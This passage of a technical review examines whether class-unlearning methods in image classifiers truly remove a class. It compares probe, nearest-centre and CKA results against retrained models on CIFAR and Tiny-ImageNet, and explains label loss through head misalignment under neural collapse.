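Yoon and colleagues would say that this standard is about policy. They distinguish removal defined by a data set from removal defined by what a model should or shouldn't be able to do. In the first kind, the retrained model is the reference for what should stay, while in the second, somebody has to decide where the boundary lies. They don't object to goals of the second kind but think they need a different name, because a network may have to lose things it never learned from the removed data.

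### Different verdicts on the same network

In this example, a network learns zebras, horses, tigers and house cats, and then someone removes the zebras, a class whose sub-features are all shared. For simplicity, we assume that training always produces the features stripes, horse shape and cat shape, in that order, even without zebras. The table compares three ways of removing the class. The last uses the exception from the previous section, in which a late layer sets the stripe feature to zero for any horse-shaped animal.

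| How the class was removed | Features of a zebra | Stops predicting "zebra"? | Matches a retrained model? | Hides zebras from a new classifier on f(x)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining without zebras | (1, 1, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| Deleting the zebra row | (1, 1, 0) | yes | not necessarily | no |
| Deleting the row and adding the exception | (0, 1, 0) | yes | no | yes |

The retrained model meets two of the three standards. It fails the other because the probe that adds the features for stripes and horse shape still detects every zebra.

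Deleting the row leaves the features unchanged. But the other rows were trained on data that included zebras, so the scores may differ from a retrained model's, as they did in Baumhauer and colleagues' experiment with airplanes.

Suppressing stripes in horse-shaped animals hides zebras from any classifier on f(x), but nothing in pictures of horses, tigers and house cats would lead a retrained model to do this. A network with this exception satisfies knowledge deletion but doesn't match a retrained model, so the standards can't be ranked simply from lenient to strict.

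### Which standard suits which purpose

Output forgetting is enough for a shop that runs its own classifier and has stopped selling a product, because the shop doesn't mind if the network can still tell that product apart. Marino and colleagues describe a similar case under the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. If a provider removes mislabelled data for this purpose, the main test is whether accuracy improves. The provider doesn't have to guarantee the privacy of the removed examples, and removing only some of them may be enough.

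When people withdraw their data, the natural reference is a model retrained without it, because matching that model removes their contribution and keeps everyone else's. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, it is still unsettled whether and how that right applies to trained models. The paper considers deleting a whole model at one person's request an extreme reading of the right, since the model also reflects data from thousands of other people.

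Only knowledge deletion directly addresses the aim of stopping a person from being recognised, and only when outsiders can access the features. Cai and colleagues assume that the company keeps its network private and edits the features before releasing them. If it published the weights instead, it would also have to protect the earlier layers.

A single request can involve more than one of these purposes. When a class represents one person, "delete me" could mean "stop using my photographs" or "stop recognising me", and retraining may achieve the first without the second.

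### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about goals, and experiments can't settle that. But the parties also differ on four factual points.

Gao and colleagues found that probes can recognise a removed class even in models retrained without it, and attribute this largely to features that transfer from the remaining classes. If those features explained everything a probe recovers, a good probe score would not be evidence that the removed data still had an influence. But *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) reports that some removal methods leave a class easier to recover than it is from a comparable retrained model, which is evidence that something remains from the original training.

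Dehghani and colleagues object that a probe trained on labelled pictures of the removed class may build a new region for the class in feature space instead of finding an old one. Their own test uses no pictures during recovery. It generates random feature vectors and runs them through the altered network's head. The vectors that the head classifies most confidently keep the labels it gives them, and the least confident ones get the label of the removed class. The test then retrains the head on these vectors and checks it on real pictures. A good result could still come from features that any network would learn, so they also compare it with the result for a retrained model. Gao and colleagues instead focus on how much a probe can recover in absolute terms, so a method can do better than retraining by their measure.

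Lee et al. and Cai et al. think one can remove a class from the features with little harm to the remaining classes. Gao et al. expect a trade-off, because the features that reveal the removed class also help classify the others.

**Relearning speed.** Yoon and colleagues recommend testing removal by training the model further. If a little training restores the removed ability in the altered model but not in one retrained without the removed data, the altered model still carried some influence of that data. Gao and colleagues reject relearning time as a measure of removal, on the grounds that performance on the removed class is so easy to restore. Their objection applies when only the altered model's relearning time is measured. It is weaker when a retrained model gets the same further training for comparison.

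## What probes recover after a class is removed

A probe that recognises a removed class may be using features from three sources. Even an untrained network responds differently to different pictures. Training on the remaining classes adds features that also help recognise the removed one. The original training on the removed class may have added further features that the removal method left in place.

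Researchers can help separate these sources by giving the same test to an untrained network, a retrained model, the original network, and the altered network that a removal method makes from the original. If the altered network scores no higher than the retrained model, the remaining classes could account for its entire score. If it scores higher, some effect of the original training on the class has probably survived.

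### Altered networks and retrained models

Gao and colleagues tested all of these except the untrained network. They removed one class at a time and averaged the results over all ten CIFAR-10 classes and over five CIFAR-100 classes. The table shows the percentage of the removed class's test pictures classified correctly in each test. Every network's own head except the original's scored below 4% on these pictures, and most scored zero.

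| Network | CIFAR-10, linear probe | CIFAR-10, nearest centre | CIFAR-100, linear probe | CIFAR-100, nearest centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.02 | 93.99 | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Retrained model | 77.35 | 47.06 | 85.20 | 70.40 |
| Random labels | 92.49 | 80.25 | 79.00 | 87.20 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 93.70 | 77.80 | 85.60 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 62.72 | 73.60 | 71.00 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 55.30 | 72.40 | 72.40 |
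| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 52.00 | 67.20 | 41.40 |
| SVD | 61.80 | 34.54 | 67.00 | 64.80 |

After random labelling, the CIFAR-10 network classifies none of the removed class's images correctly, but a probe on its features reaches 92.49%, within two points of the original. The retrained model, which never trained on the class, also scores 0% at the output, but a probe on its features reaches 77.35%. Features learned from the other nine classes could therefore account for most of the probe's accuracy after random labelling. The 15-point difference suggests that the network also keeps some of what it originally learned from the removed class.

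Probe scores vary a good deal between methods. SalUn and random labelling score nearly the same. SCRUB scores slightly below the retrained model, and NegGrad+ and SVD score about 10 and 16 points below it, so these methods do change the features. Plots of CIFAR-10 features in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* show a similar division. After random labelling or SalUn, the features look much like the original network's. After gradient ascent, the reversed training that NegGrad uses, the features of the removed class's images are scattered, as in a retrained model. Even so, the lowest probe score in the CIFAR-10 column is 61.80%, compared with 10% for guessing.

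On CIFAR-100, the retrained model's probe scores 85.20%, compared with 75.00% for the original's. Some of the difference may be chance, since the figures cover only five classes with 100 test images each, and the original's scores had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points across those classes.

The probe may also score well on the removed class because it overuses that class's label. On pictures from the remaining classes, the retrained model's own head is right 76.01% of the time, while the probe, which has one more class to choose from, is right 74.09% of the time, a difference of about 190 pictures. If the probe gave most of these the removed class's label, it was using that label far too often, which would also raise its accuracy on the removed class's own pictures. For the original network, the two scores are almost equal (74.61% and 74.53%). Accuracy on the removed class doesn't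 count pictures from other classes that are wrongly given its label, so it can make the class look easier to recognise than it is.

### Removing several classes at once

The example of the zebra and the tiger suggested that a retrained model should retain less information about a removed class when related classes are removed too. Gao and colleagues' experiments on removing several classes at once provide some evidence on this. They removed three classes from CIFAR-10. They removed ten at a time from CIFAR-100, making up two whole groups of related classes, such as fish and aquatic mammals. They also removed blocks of 20 consecutive classes from Tiny-ImageNet, whose usual order places many related classes next to each other. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on the removed classes, in per cent.

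| Classes removed | Original | Retrained model | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.02 | 77.35 | 92.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.00 | 67.33 | 90.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.00 | 85.20 | 79.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.90 | 60.94 | 72.08 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.80 | 46.40 | 58.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.08 | 30.36 | 57.82 |

Removing more classes lowers the retrained model's score by 10 to 24 points, but lowers the score after random labelling by at most 7. Random labelling's lead over the retrained model therefore grows from 15 to 23 points on CIFAR-10 and from 12 to 27 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, random labelling goes from 6 points behind to 11 ahead. In all three experiments with several classes, each of the six removal methods in the first table scored above the retrained model, including those that scored below it for a single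 CIFAR-10 class. However, SVD often failed to remove the labels.

This fall would be expected if a retrained model learns a class's sub-features from related classes. It could also occur because the retrained model has less data and fewer distinctions to learn, or because the probe now has to tell the removed classes apart from one another as well as from the rest. Removing ten unrelated classes for comparison would show how much of the fall comes from the loss of related classes.

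With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, a probe on the randomly labelled network recognises nearly twice as many of their pictures as a probe on the retrained model. The retrained model also learns shared features from the remaining classes, so those features can't explain the growing gap.

### Adding an untrained network

Habbati and colleagues included all four networks. They ran the five-picture nearest-centre test on ten classes from each data set and repeated it with three random seeds. These are the average percentages of the removed class's pictures that the test recovered:

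| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 25.5 | 22.4 |
| Retrained model | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| SalUn | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random labels | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Original | 94.3 | 67.9 |

On CIFAR-10, removal barely lowers the score. Which weights SalUn updated also made little difference. When Habbati and colleagues replaced SalUn's selection with a random half of the weights, the score was 93.9%.

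SalUn's CIFAR-10 score splits into three parts:

93.2 = 25.5 (untrained network) + 16.0 (gain from training on the other nine classes) + 51.7 (the rest)

By this measure, more than half of what the test recovers depends on the original training. Gao and colleagues found a similar difference when they computed the centres from all the training pictures, with 93.70% for SalUn and 47.06% for the retrained model.

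The split divides the scores into three parts, but it doesn't divide the features. The percentage of pictures classified correctly doesn't measure an amount of information, and the original network learned all ten classes together, so nobody can trace the 16.0 points to particular features. Habbati and colleagues also trained the original networks for 182 passes over the data and the retrained models for 40. With longer retraining, the middle part might have been larger and the last part smaller.

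The split also depends heavily on the test. With a linear probe, Habbati and colleagues got 98.0% for SalUn and 91.8% for the retrained model, so the last part, the difference between the two models, shrinks from 51.7 points to 6.2. The removed class no longer forms a tight cluster in the retrained model, but a linear probe can still separate most of it from the other classes.

Another measure, the silhouette, compares how close a picture is to others of its own class with how close it is to the nearest other class, on a scale from −1 to 1. The removed class's silhouette was 0.62 after SalUn and −0.09 in the retrained model, where its pictures were on average slightly closer to another class than to each other.

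Small differences between probe scores near 100% can also reflect large differences in how far apart the features are. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model with two equally common groups of features, each a round cloud with the same spread. If the centres are d standard deviations apart, the best linear classifier has an accuracy of Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 92% then requires a distance of about 2.8 standard deviations, while 98% requires about 4.1, almost half as far again. Real features aren't so tidy, so these figures are only illustrative.

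### Why the difference disappears on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the altered networks score 25.5% to 27.4% on the nearest-centre test, about the same as the retrained model and barely above the untrained network. The original network scores 67.9%, so the removal seems to have worked about as well as retraining.

The linear probe gives a different result, scoring 92.5% for SalUn and 87.4% for the retrained model. This gap of about five points is similar to the one on CIFAR-10. Both scores are far above the networks' accuracy on the remaining classes, which is a little over 70%. The ten classes may be easier than average, or the probe may assign the removed class's label too often. These explanations would apply to both networks, so the gap is more informative than either score.

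A further experiment by Habbati and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. They repeated the random labelling but froze the last block of layers and the head, so that only earlier layers could change. The network still labelled at most 4% of the removed class's pictures correctly. But the nearest-centre test recovered 59.0% of them, close to the original's 67.9%, and the probe scored 92.2%, almost the same as before. So the nearest-centre test's usual fall to about 25% comes from changes in the last block. Those changes rearrange the class enough that the test misses most of its pictures, but a linear boundary can still separate it.

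Using only five pictures also makes the test noisy. Let V be the average squared distance between a class's pictures and its true centre. The average squared distance from a new picture to a centre estimated from five others is V + V/5, or 1.2V. The extra 0.2V is negligible for a tight class, but for a loose class with 99 neighbours it can be enough to make another class's centre the closest. As a result, the score for the same class could change by 20 to 44 points from one seed to another.

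Gao and colleagues compute their centres from every training picture, which avoids most of this error. On CIFAR-100, these centres give 87.20% for random labels and 85.60% for SalUn, against 70.40% for the retrained model. The comparison covers only five classes, with standard deviations of about 9 to 11 points, but it suggests that the five-picture test showed no gap more because of how the test works than because of the features.

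### More accurate networks

Cai and colleagues ran linear probes on retrained models in 66 settings, each a combination of a data set, a network and a number of removed classes. The probes recognised the removed classes better in settings where the original network was more accurate on the remaining classes. Differences in difficulty between data sets could explain this pattern, because both the network and the probe will do well on an easy data set. But the probe's score also rose during retraining, as the model became more accurate on the same data, which is better evidence that learning the remaining classes well creates features that identify the missing ones.

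Cai and colleagues tested a probe on CIFAR-100 with two ResNet-18s, one retrained without the removed classes and one untrained. The probe recognised 75.50% of the removed classes' images from the retrained network's features and 4.61% from the untrained network's. Nearly all of its accuracy therefore depended on training with the other classes.

In Habbati and colleagues' nearest-centre test, by contrast, the untrained network scored 22.4% on CIFAR-100, almost as much as the retrained model. Their ten classes include clouds and maple trees, which an untrained network may be able to distinguish by colour and texture. The two studies also use different tests, so an untrained score is a useful baseline only for other scores from the same study.

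Averaged over 21 classification settings, Cai and colleagues' probe scored 80.11% on the original networks and 78.44% on the retrained models. The gap is small partly because 12 of those settings use a frozen, pretrained feature extractor. Retraining changes only the head in those settings, so the probe gets the same features before and after. If the probe's scores don't differ in those 12 settings, they differ by about four points on average in the other nine.

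The loss was larger in two harder tasks on the PASCAL VOC 2012 pictures, which show everyday scenes. When the task was to mark the exact area of each object, removing five classes reduced the probe's overlap with the true area from 67.56% for the original network to 42.26% for the retrained one. When the task was to draw boxes around objects, a standard precision score fell from 63.38% to 40.11%. How much survives retraining therefore depends on the task as well as the classes.

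### What a probe score cannot show by itself

The researcher supplies a probe's class labels, so a sceptic can object that none of these scores shows that a network has knowledge of the removed class. Any good set of visual features will separate zebras from other animals, including features from a network that was never trained on zebras.

A probe can score 77% or 92% on retrained models that never trained on the class, so the same raw score on an altered network is no evidence that the removal failed to undo the original training.

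Yu and colleagues accept this point and build their test around it. They study a setting in which several parties each hold part of every picture, turn their part into features, and send these to another party that holds the labels. The features are therefore visible to others. Their probe has to decide only whether a picture belongs to the removed class, and they measure what they call the forgetting gap:

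(probe accuracy on the altered network) − (probe accuracy on the retrained model)

Among methods that passed the output tests, the gap reached 15.4 points. This figure should be read with some caution because many of the methods worked poorly in this setting. On CIFAR-10, the network still recognised 88.2% of the removed class after SSD. Boundary Unlearning removed the label completely but cut accuracy on the remaining classes to 47.4%, compared with 89.7% for the retrained model.

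Yu and colleagues also removed a random 5% or 10% of the training pictures instead of a whole class. The probe had to tell the removed pictures from the others, and its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. This supports part of the sceptic's case, because the probe mainly detects what a picture shows from the features and finds no sign of whether that picture was in the training data.

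Probing both the altered network and a model retrained without the class can show whether the removed data still has an influence. Both probes get the same labels, so the labels can't explain why one does better. The comparison is fair only if the two networks had similar training and the probes had the same data and settings. If so, a better result on the altered network shows that the original training left something useful for recognising the class, but not that the network uses it.

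For knowledge deletion, the raw score still matters, wherever the features came from.

### Why studies disagree about retrained models

Three studies ran linear probes on a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class and got very different results. The probe scored 91.8% in Habbati and colleagues' study, 77.35% in Gao and colleagues' study, and 45.14% in *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026).

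The low figure is probably due mostly to the probe's short training. Yong and colleagues trained it for ten passes over the data with a small learning rate. Two of their other choices should have raised the score. They started the networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which provide a broad set of visual features, and they scored the probe on the same labelled pictures of the removed class that it was trained on. On the original network, the same short training reached 98.20% because the class forms a tight cluster, and a probe can quickly find a boundary around it. In a retrained model the class is more scattered, so finding the boundary takes longer. The score after short training therefore depends on how easy the boundary is to find as well as whether one exists.

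The difference between the other two studies is harder to explain. Habbati and colleagues varied their training pictures more heavily. They changed colours and blanked out patches as well as cropping and flipping, which may produce features that work better for new classes. Longer training can't be the reason, since Habbati and colleagues retrained for 40 passes and Gao and colleagues retrained for up to 200.

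Probe scores agree better across studies when they are measured relative to the retrained model's score. SCRUB scored 46.02% in Yong and colleagues' study and 74.79% in Gao and colleagues' study, but both scores were within three points of the retrained model's score in the same study. The size of a gap can still change with the protocol. The original network scored 17 points above the retrained model in Gao and colleagues' study and 53 points above it in Yong and colleagues' study.

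### Comparing the whole arrangement of features

A probe looks for one boundary. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how two networks arrange the same set of pictures. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run n pictures through both networks, and write the features as two grids, X and Y, with one row for each picture.
2. Subtract each feature's average, so that only differences between the pictures remain.
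3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is an n-by-n table of how similar every picture is to every other one, according to one of the networks.
4. Compare the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. Because the tables compare pictures with each other, CKA doesn't depend on the order in which each network stores its features.

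Suppose two networks have one feature each, and we compare them on three pictures, two of zebras and one of a horse. The first network gives the pictures the values 1, 1 and −2, so the two zebras have the same value. The second gives them 1, −2 and 1, so the first zebra has the same value as the horse. Then ⟨K, L⟩ is 9 and both ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are 6, so CKA is 9/36, or 0.25.

Because retrained models vary with the random seed, Yong and colleagues trained ten of them on CIFAR-10 and compared every pair. On pictures of the removed class, the reference range for CKA was 0.777 to 0.836. They then compared other networks with the ten:

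| Network | Linear probe, removed class (%) | Average CKA with the retrained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.20 | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 45.14 | 0.800 |
| SSD | 70.24 | 0.603 |
| SCRUB | 46.02 | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 74.68 | 0.087 |
| UNSIR | 54.18 | 0.017 |

SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the removed data, and Amnesiac is a relabelling method. Every altered network that Yong and colleagues tested, including two from a method designed to change the features, fell outside the range for ten retrained models. An additional retrained model, held out as a check, fell inside that range.

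CKA can reveal differences that a probe misses. Probe results for SCRUB are almost the same as for a retrained model, but SCRUB's CKA with the retrained model is 0.517, lower than the original network's. SCRUB has made the class harder to separate without arranging the class's images the way retraining does.

CKA measures any departure from the retrained models, whether the network has kept too much or lost too much, so a low CKA doesn't mean that more of the class is left. UNSIR has the lowest CKA in the table because it damaged the whole network, which got only 27.55% of the remaining classes' pictures right. Amnesiac also has a very low CKA, but its probe score is high.

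CKA also stays the same on pictures of the removed class if a network shifts all their features by the same amount in the same direction, because subtracting the average cancels the shift. Such a shift could move the class away from its neighbours or right on top of them. Yong and colleagues therefore also compared the directions in which the average features moved from their positions in the original network. On the removed class, SCRUB moved them in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine of 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. On the remaining classes, the cosine was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for the extra retrained model, so SCRUB also disturbed those classes in a way that retraining would not.

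Habbati and colleagues instead used CKA to measure how far each network had moved from the original. After removal, the earlier layers stayed very similar to the original's, and most of the change was in the last block. When airplanes were the removed class, CKA in that block was between 0.57 and 0.62 for SalUn, depending on the seed, and 0.21 for the retrained model. SalUn's representations of airplane pictures therefore stayed much closer to the original's than the retrained model's did. Yong and colleagues' original and retrained networks are more alike than Habbati and colleagues', with a CKA of 0.580, perhaps because all of Yong and colleagues' networks started from CIFAR-100 weights.

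### Measuring information in several layers

Linear probes and CKA do not show whether a more complex classifier could find the removed class, and most of the results above come from the last layer of features. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* addresses both limitations with the information difference index, which uses the mutual information between intermediate-layer features and the labels the network should forget.

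Mutual information measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about a label. If the removed class makes up one picture in ten, the uncertainty about whether a picture belongs to it is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

Features can provide anywhere from 0 bits, if they are unrelated to the class, to all 0.47 bits, if they always identify it. Unlike probe accuracy, the number of bits doesn't depend on whether the boundary is straight.

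Looking at several layers is useful because a removal method may discard the information just before the head but leave it intact in earlier layers, as in the example where a late layer hid the zebra's stripes. Many recent methods leave substantial information in the intermediate layers, as measured by the new index, even when they do well on output tests.

A retrained model's features also contain information about the removed class, so the index compares the altered network with a retrained model. It is the difference between their mutual information values, divided by the same difference for the original network. A retrained model therefore scores 0 and the original network scores 1. For features with hundreds of entries, though, researchers can only estimate mutual information, usually by training another model on labelled examples, so the score depends partly on how good that model is.

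## Why the label disappears while the features stay

Random labelling can change every weight in a network. On CIFAR-10, it reduces accuracy on the removed class to zero, yet a probe on the features does almost as well as before. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the head and the features. They argue that the training turns the removed class's row of the head away from the class's features, which hardly need to move. Their argument relies on a pattern that appears in classifiers late in training.

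### Neural collapse

Researchers often go on training a classifier after it has labelled every training picture correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho measured the features in this late phase for three kinds of network on seven data sets. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), they named the pattern they found neural collapse. It has four parts:

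1. The features of a class's training pictures gather at the class's centre, which is their average.
2. The centres spread out evenly, as far from one another as they can get.
3. Each row of the head lines up with the centre of its class.
4. The head therefore gives the same labels as the nearest-centre test.

Each class centre is measured from the average of all the centres and scaled to length 1. With C equally common classes, the inner product of any two centres is then exactly −1/(C − 1), as *POUR* (2025) sets out. Three centres form an equilateral triangle. With ten, the inner product is −1/9, so any two centres are about 96 degrees apart.

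If the rows of the head equal these centres and b = 0, a picture of a zebra scores 1 on the zebra row and −1/9 on each of the nine others. To stop the network from predicting "zebra", training only has to bring the zebra score below one of the others.

Real networks approach this state gradually. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), signs of it appear before the network has fitted all its training images, and they grow stronger as training continues.

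### How the head turns away from the class

Training changes the head in small steps. For a picture x, one step changes the row of class j by

η × (t_j − p_j) × f(x)

where η is the step size, t_j is 1 for the label the picture carries and 0 for all other labels, and p_j is the probability the network gives to class j. Ordinary training therefore moves the correct row towards the picture's features and moves every other row away from them.

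NegGrad flips the sign of the gradient for pictures of the removed class. In a collapsed network these pictures all have the same features, the class centre m, so their updates all lie along one line. If p is the probability of the removed label and p_j is the probability of another class j, each step changes the removed label's row by −η(1 − p)m and row j by +ηp_j m. The other labels' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so with ten classes the changes to the nine other rows add up to the same size as the change to the removed class's row, and each is a ninth of that size on average.

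Random labelling turns the removed class's row in the same direction as NegGrad, but its updates shrink as p falls, while NegGrad's grow. Random labelling never gives an image the removed label, so it changes that label's row by −ηpm, which approaches zero as p does.

Gao and colleagues worked out where NegGrad leads if only the head responds. They assume that the original network has collapsed completely and that the class centres stay fixed during the removal. They also add a penalty on large weights, without which the removed class's row could grow for ever. Their Proposition 1 gives the resulting head:

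row of the removed class = −(1 − γ) × (its own centre)

row of a remaining class i ∝ α × (centre of class i) + β × (centre of the removed class)

where α, β and γ all lie between 0 and 1, and ∝ means "equal up to a positive factor". The removed class's row ends up pointing in exactly the opposite direction to its centre.

Suppose there are ten classes, with α = 0.9, β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and a positive factor of 1. On a picture of the removed class, the row for each remaining class scores 0.9 × (−1/9) + 0.1 = 0, and the removed class's own row scores −0.8. The table lists all the scores before and after the removal.

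| Row of the head | Removed-class picture, before | Removed-class picture, after | Remaining-class picture, before | Remaining-class picture, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed class | 1 | −0.80 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| The picture's own class, if it remains | – | – | 1 | 0.89 |
| Any other remaining class | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The removed label now gets the lowest score on pictures of its own class, while pictures of the remaining classes still get the right label by a wide margin. The removed class's row of weights in the final layer has rotated by 180 degrees, and the other rows by about 6. The features haven't changed, so replacing the removed class's row with one equal to the class's old centre would restore the class.

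The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the proposition doesn't guarantee such a good result for the remaining classes. Its bounds also allow α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. A picture of a remaining class would then score 0 on its own row and 0.09 on the removed class's row, so the network would mislabel it. Gao and colleagues prove only that accuracy on the removed class falls to zero. Their evidence that the other rows barely move comes from measurements.

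For each class, they scaled the row and the centre to length 1 and measured the distance between them. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. In the worked example, it is 2 for the removed class and 0.11 for each of the others. When they removed single classes from CIFAR-10 networks, the distance grew for the removed class and stayed much the same for the rest. They call this feature-classifier misalignment.

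The timing also fits this explanation. When random labelling was used to remove the airplane class, the network stopped predicting "airplane" within the first few training steps, but the scores from the linear probe and the nearest-centre test hardly changed over the whole run.

The account fits random labelling and SalUn better than NegGrad+, although the proposition describes NegGrad. The proposition assumes fixed centres, but the probe scores showed that NegGrad+ also changes the features. So the proposition shows that turning the classification head would be enough to remove the label, but not that gradient ascent changes only the head.

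### Training the head alone

The head-only runs test directly whether the head is enough. Gao and colleagues ran seven methods this way on CIFAR-10 with one class removed, and all seven brought accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less. Removing ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 is harder. The table gives the accuracy of the network's own output, in per cent.

| Method | Removed classes, whole network trained | Removed classes, head only | Remaining classes, whole network trained | Remaining classes, head only |
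| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 2.32 | 72.19 | 74.09 |
| SalUn | 0.06 | 4.18 | 72.92 | 73.98 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.28 | 0.00 | 70.80 | 66.85 |
| SCRUB | 0.32 | 0.00 | 74.56 | 74.01 |
| UNSIR | 14.58 | 0.52 | 73.58 | 74.27 |
| SVD | 55.56 | 50.56 | 73.10 | 74.13 |
| Training on the remaining classes | 64.96 | 0.00 | 74.53 | 73.51 |

Changing only the head works about as well as changing the whole network, except that NegGrad+ loses four points on the remaining classes. SVD fails in both cases. After any head-only run, a probe on the features would score the same as before the removal, because the layers that produce them have not changed.

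The last row is odd. Training on only the remaining classes removed the labels completely when only the head could change, but left most of the removed classes' pictures correctly labelled when the whole network could change. The geometry of neural collapse doesn't predict the head-only result. With one class removed, pictures of the nine others push the removed class's row in the head away from their own centres. Those nine centres add up to minus the removed class's centre, so the combined push is towards the removed class.

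The proposition leaves out b, the constant that the head adds to each score. Every picture of a remaining class pushes the removed class's constant down, whatever features the picture has. In the worked example, a constant of −2 would lower the removed class's original score on its own pictures from 1 to −1, below all the other scores, without turning any row.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that several removal methods use this route. When they removed cats from a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, these methods drove the constant for "cat" strongly negative. They point out that a large negative constant doesn't prove that the removal succeeded and isn't necessarily harmful. A model retrained without cats would presumably learn a large negative constant too if its head kept a row for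 them, since "cat" would never be the right answer.

Networks that learn one task after another show a similar split between head and features, although nobody is trying to remove anything. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, in which the output fails on an old task, from deep forgetting, in which the features no longer separate the old classes. In networks that store old examples and mix them into later training, a very small store was enough to keep the old classes linearly separable, but preventing shallow forgetting usually took a much larger one. Hess and colleagues saw features disappear in networks that never went back to earlier pictures, so the two results are compatible.

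### Whether it matters which weights change

The head-only runs show that a removal method can leave the features unchanged, but most methods can change the whole network, which these runs don't test. SalUn selects which weights to change, but on CIFAR-10 the class was just as easy to recover when the weights were chosen at random. Habbati and colleagues examined this more closely.

All three conditions started from the same trained ResNet-18 and used the same random-label loss, learning rate and ten passes of training. They differed only in the mask, the set of weights that could change. One used the half of the weights that SalUn selected, another used a random half, and the third had no mask, so every weight could change.

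An experiment can fail to find a difference simply because it is too small. Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the data show that the true difference is probably within a fixed margin, here five percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the three conditions were equivalent in both the linear probe and the five-picture nearest-centre test, and their average probe scores differed by at most 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the probe scores were again equivalent, differing by at most 0.6 points, but the nearest-centre test was too noisy to show whether the conditions were equivalent. SalUn's way of choosing weights therefore made no measurable difference to how much of the class could be recovered.

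They argue that all three conditions end up changing the same part of the network. They calculated how the loss responds to each weight (the gradient), squared these values and summed them by layer. For a small training step, each layer's sum measures its contribution to the change in the loss. The last two of the network's four blocks and the head accounted for about 92% of the total on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. Under any mask that leaves many of these weights free, training will therefore mostly change these layers.

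Much of the gradient's concentration in the late layers comes from the design of ResNet-18, which puts most of its weights near the end. The last two blocks and the head contain about 94% of the network's weights, calculated from the figures Habbati and colleagues give for their masks, so the gradient is no more concentrated in these layers than the weights are. The gradient for the remaining classes also had about 95% of its total there, so the concentration isn't particular to the removed class.

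They also measured the overlap between masks, which is the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves of the weights share a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters, so their overlap is 1/3. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's masks for two different classes had an average overlap of 0.397, and a class's mask had an overlap of 0.395 with one computed from the remaining classes.

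Habbati and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that SalUn picks largely the same weights whatever the class. An overlap of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, when chance alone would give 50%, so masks for different classes are mostly no more alike than random ones. When they kept the pictures and changed only the rule for choosing weights, the overlap was 0.83 on CIFAR-10. The masks therefore seem to depend a good deal on the pictures, and perhaps on the class. The stronger evidence against SalUn's selection is that a random half of the weights gave the same result.

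### Removing the label with the last layers frozen

If ordinary removal happens mostly through changes to the late layers, the network may need to change those layers to lose the label. Habbati and colleagues' runs with the last block and the head frozen test this, because only 24.8% of the weights could change.

The label still disappeared in all 60 runs on the two data sets. Accuracy on the removed class fell to between 0% and 4%, and accuracy on the remaining classes stayed close to that of a retrained model. The frozen networks took longer, typically two or three passes on CIFAR-100 compared with one for SalUn. As Habbati and colleagues note, the result refutes the hypothesis that output forgetting needs changes to the late layers.

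The removed class also stayed separable. A linear probe on the CIFAR-10 features recognised 96.8% of its pictures, compared with 98.0% after SalUn and 91.8% for the retrained model. With the learning rate tripled to force a larger change, the probe still scored 96.4%.

This can't be the mechanism in Proposition 1, because the rows of a frozen head can't turn. The features must have moved instead. The early layers changed, so the last block receives different inputs and produces different features for the removed class.

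A second calculation with ten collapsed classes shows how the features can move and still give the class away. Keep every row equal to its original centre, and suppose that training moves all the zebra pictures to the point

0.4 × (zebra centre) + 0.6 × (horse centre)

For zebras, the zebra row gives a score of 0.4 − 0.6/9 = 0.33 and the horse row gives 0.6 − 0.4/9 = 0.56, so the network predicts "horse". But the zebras still form their own group, well away from the horses. A probe can distinguish them using the old zebra row with a threshold of 0.1, because zebras score 0.33 on it and every other class scores −0.11.

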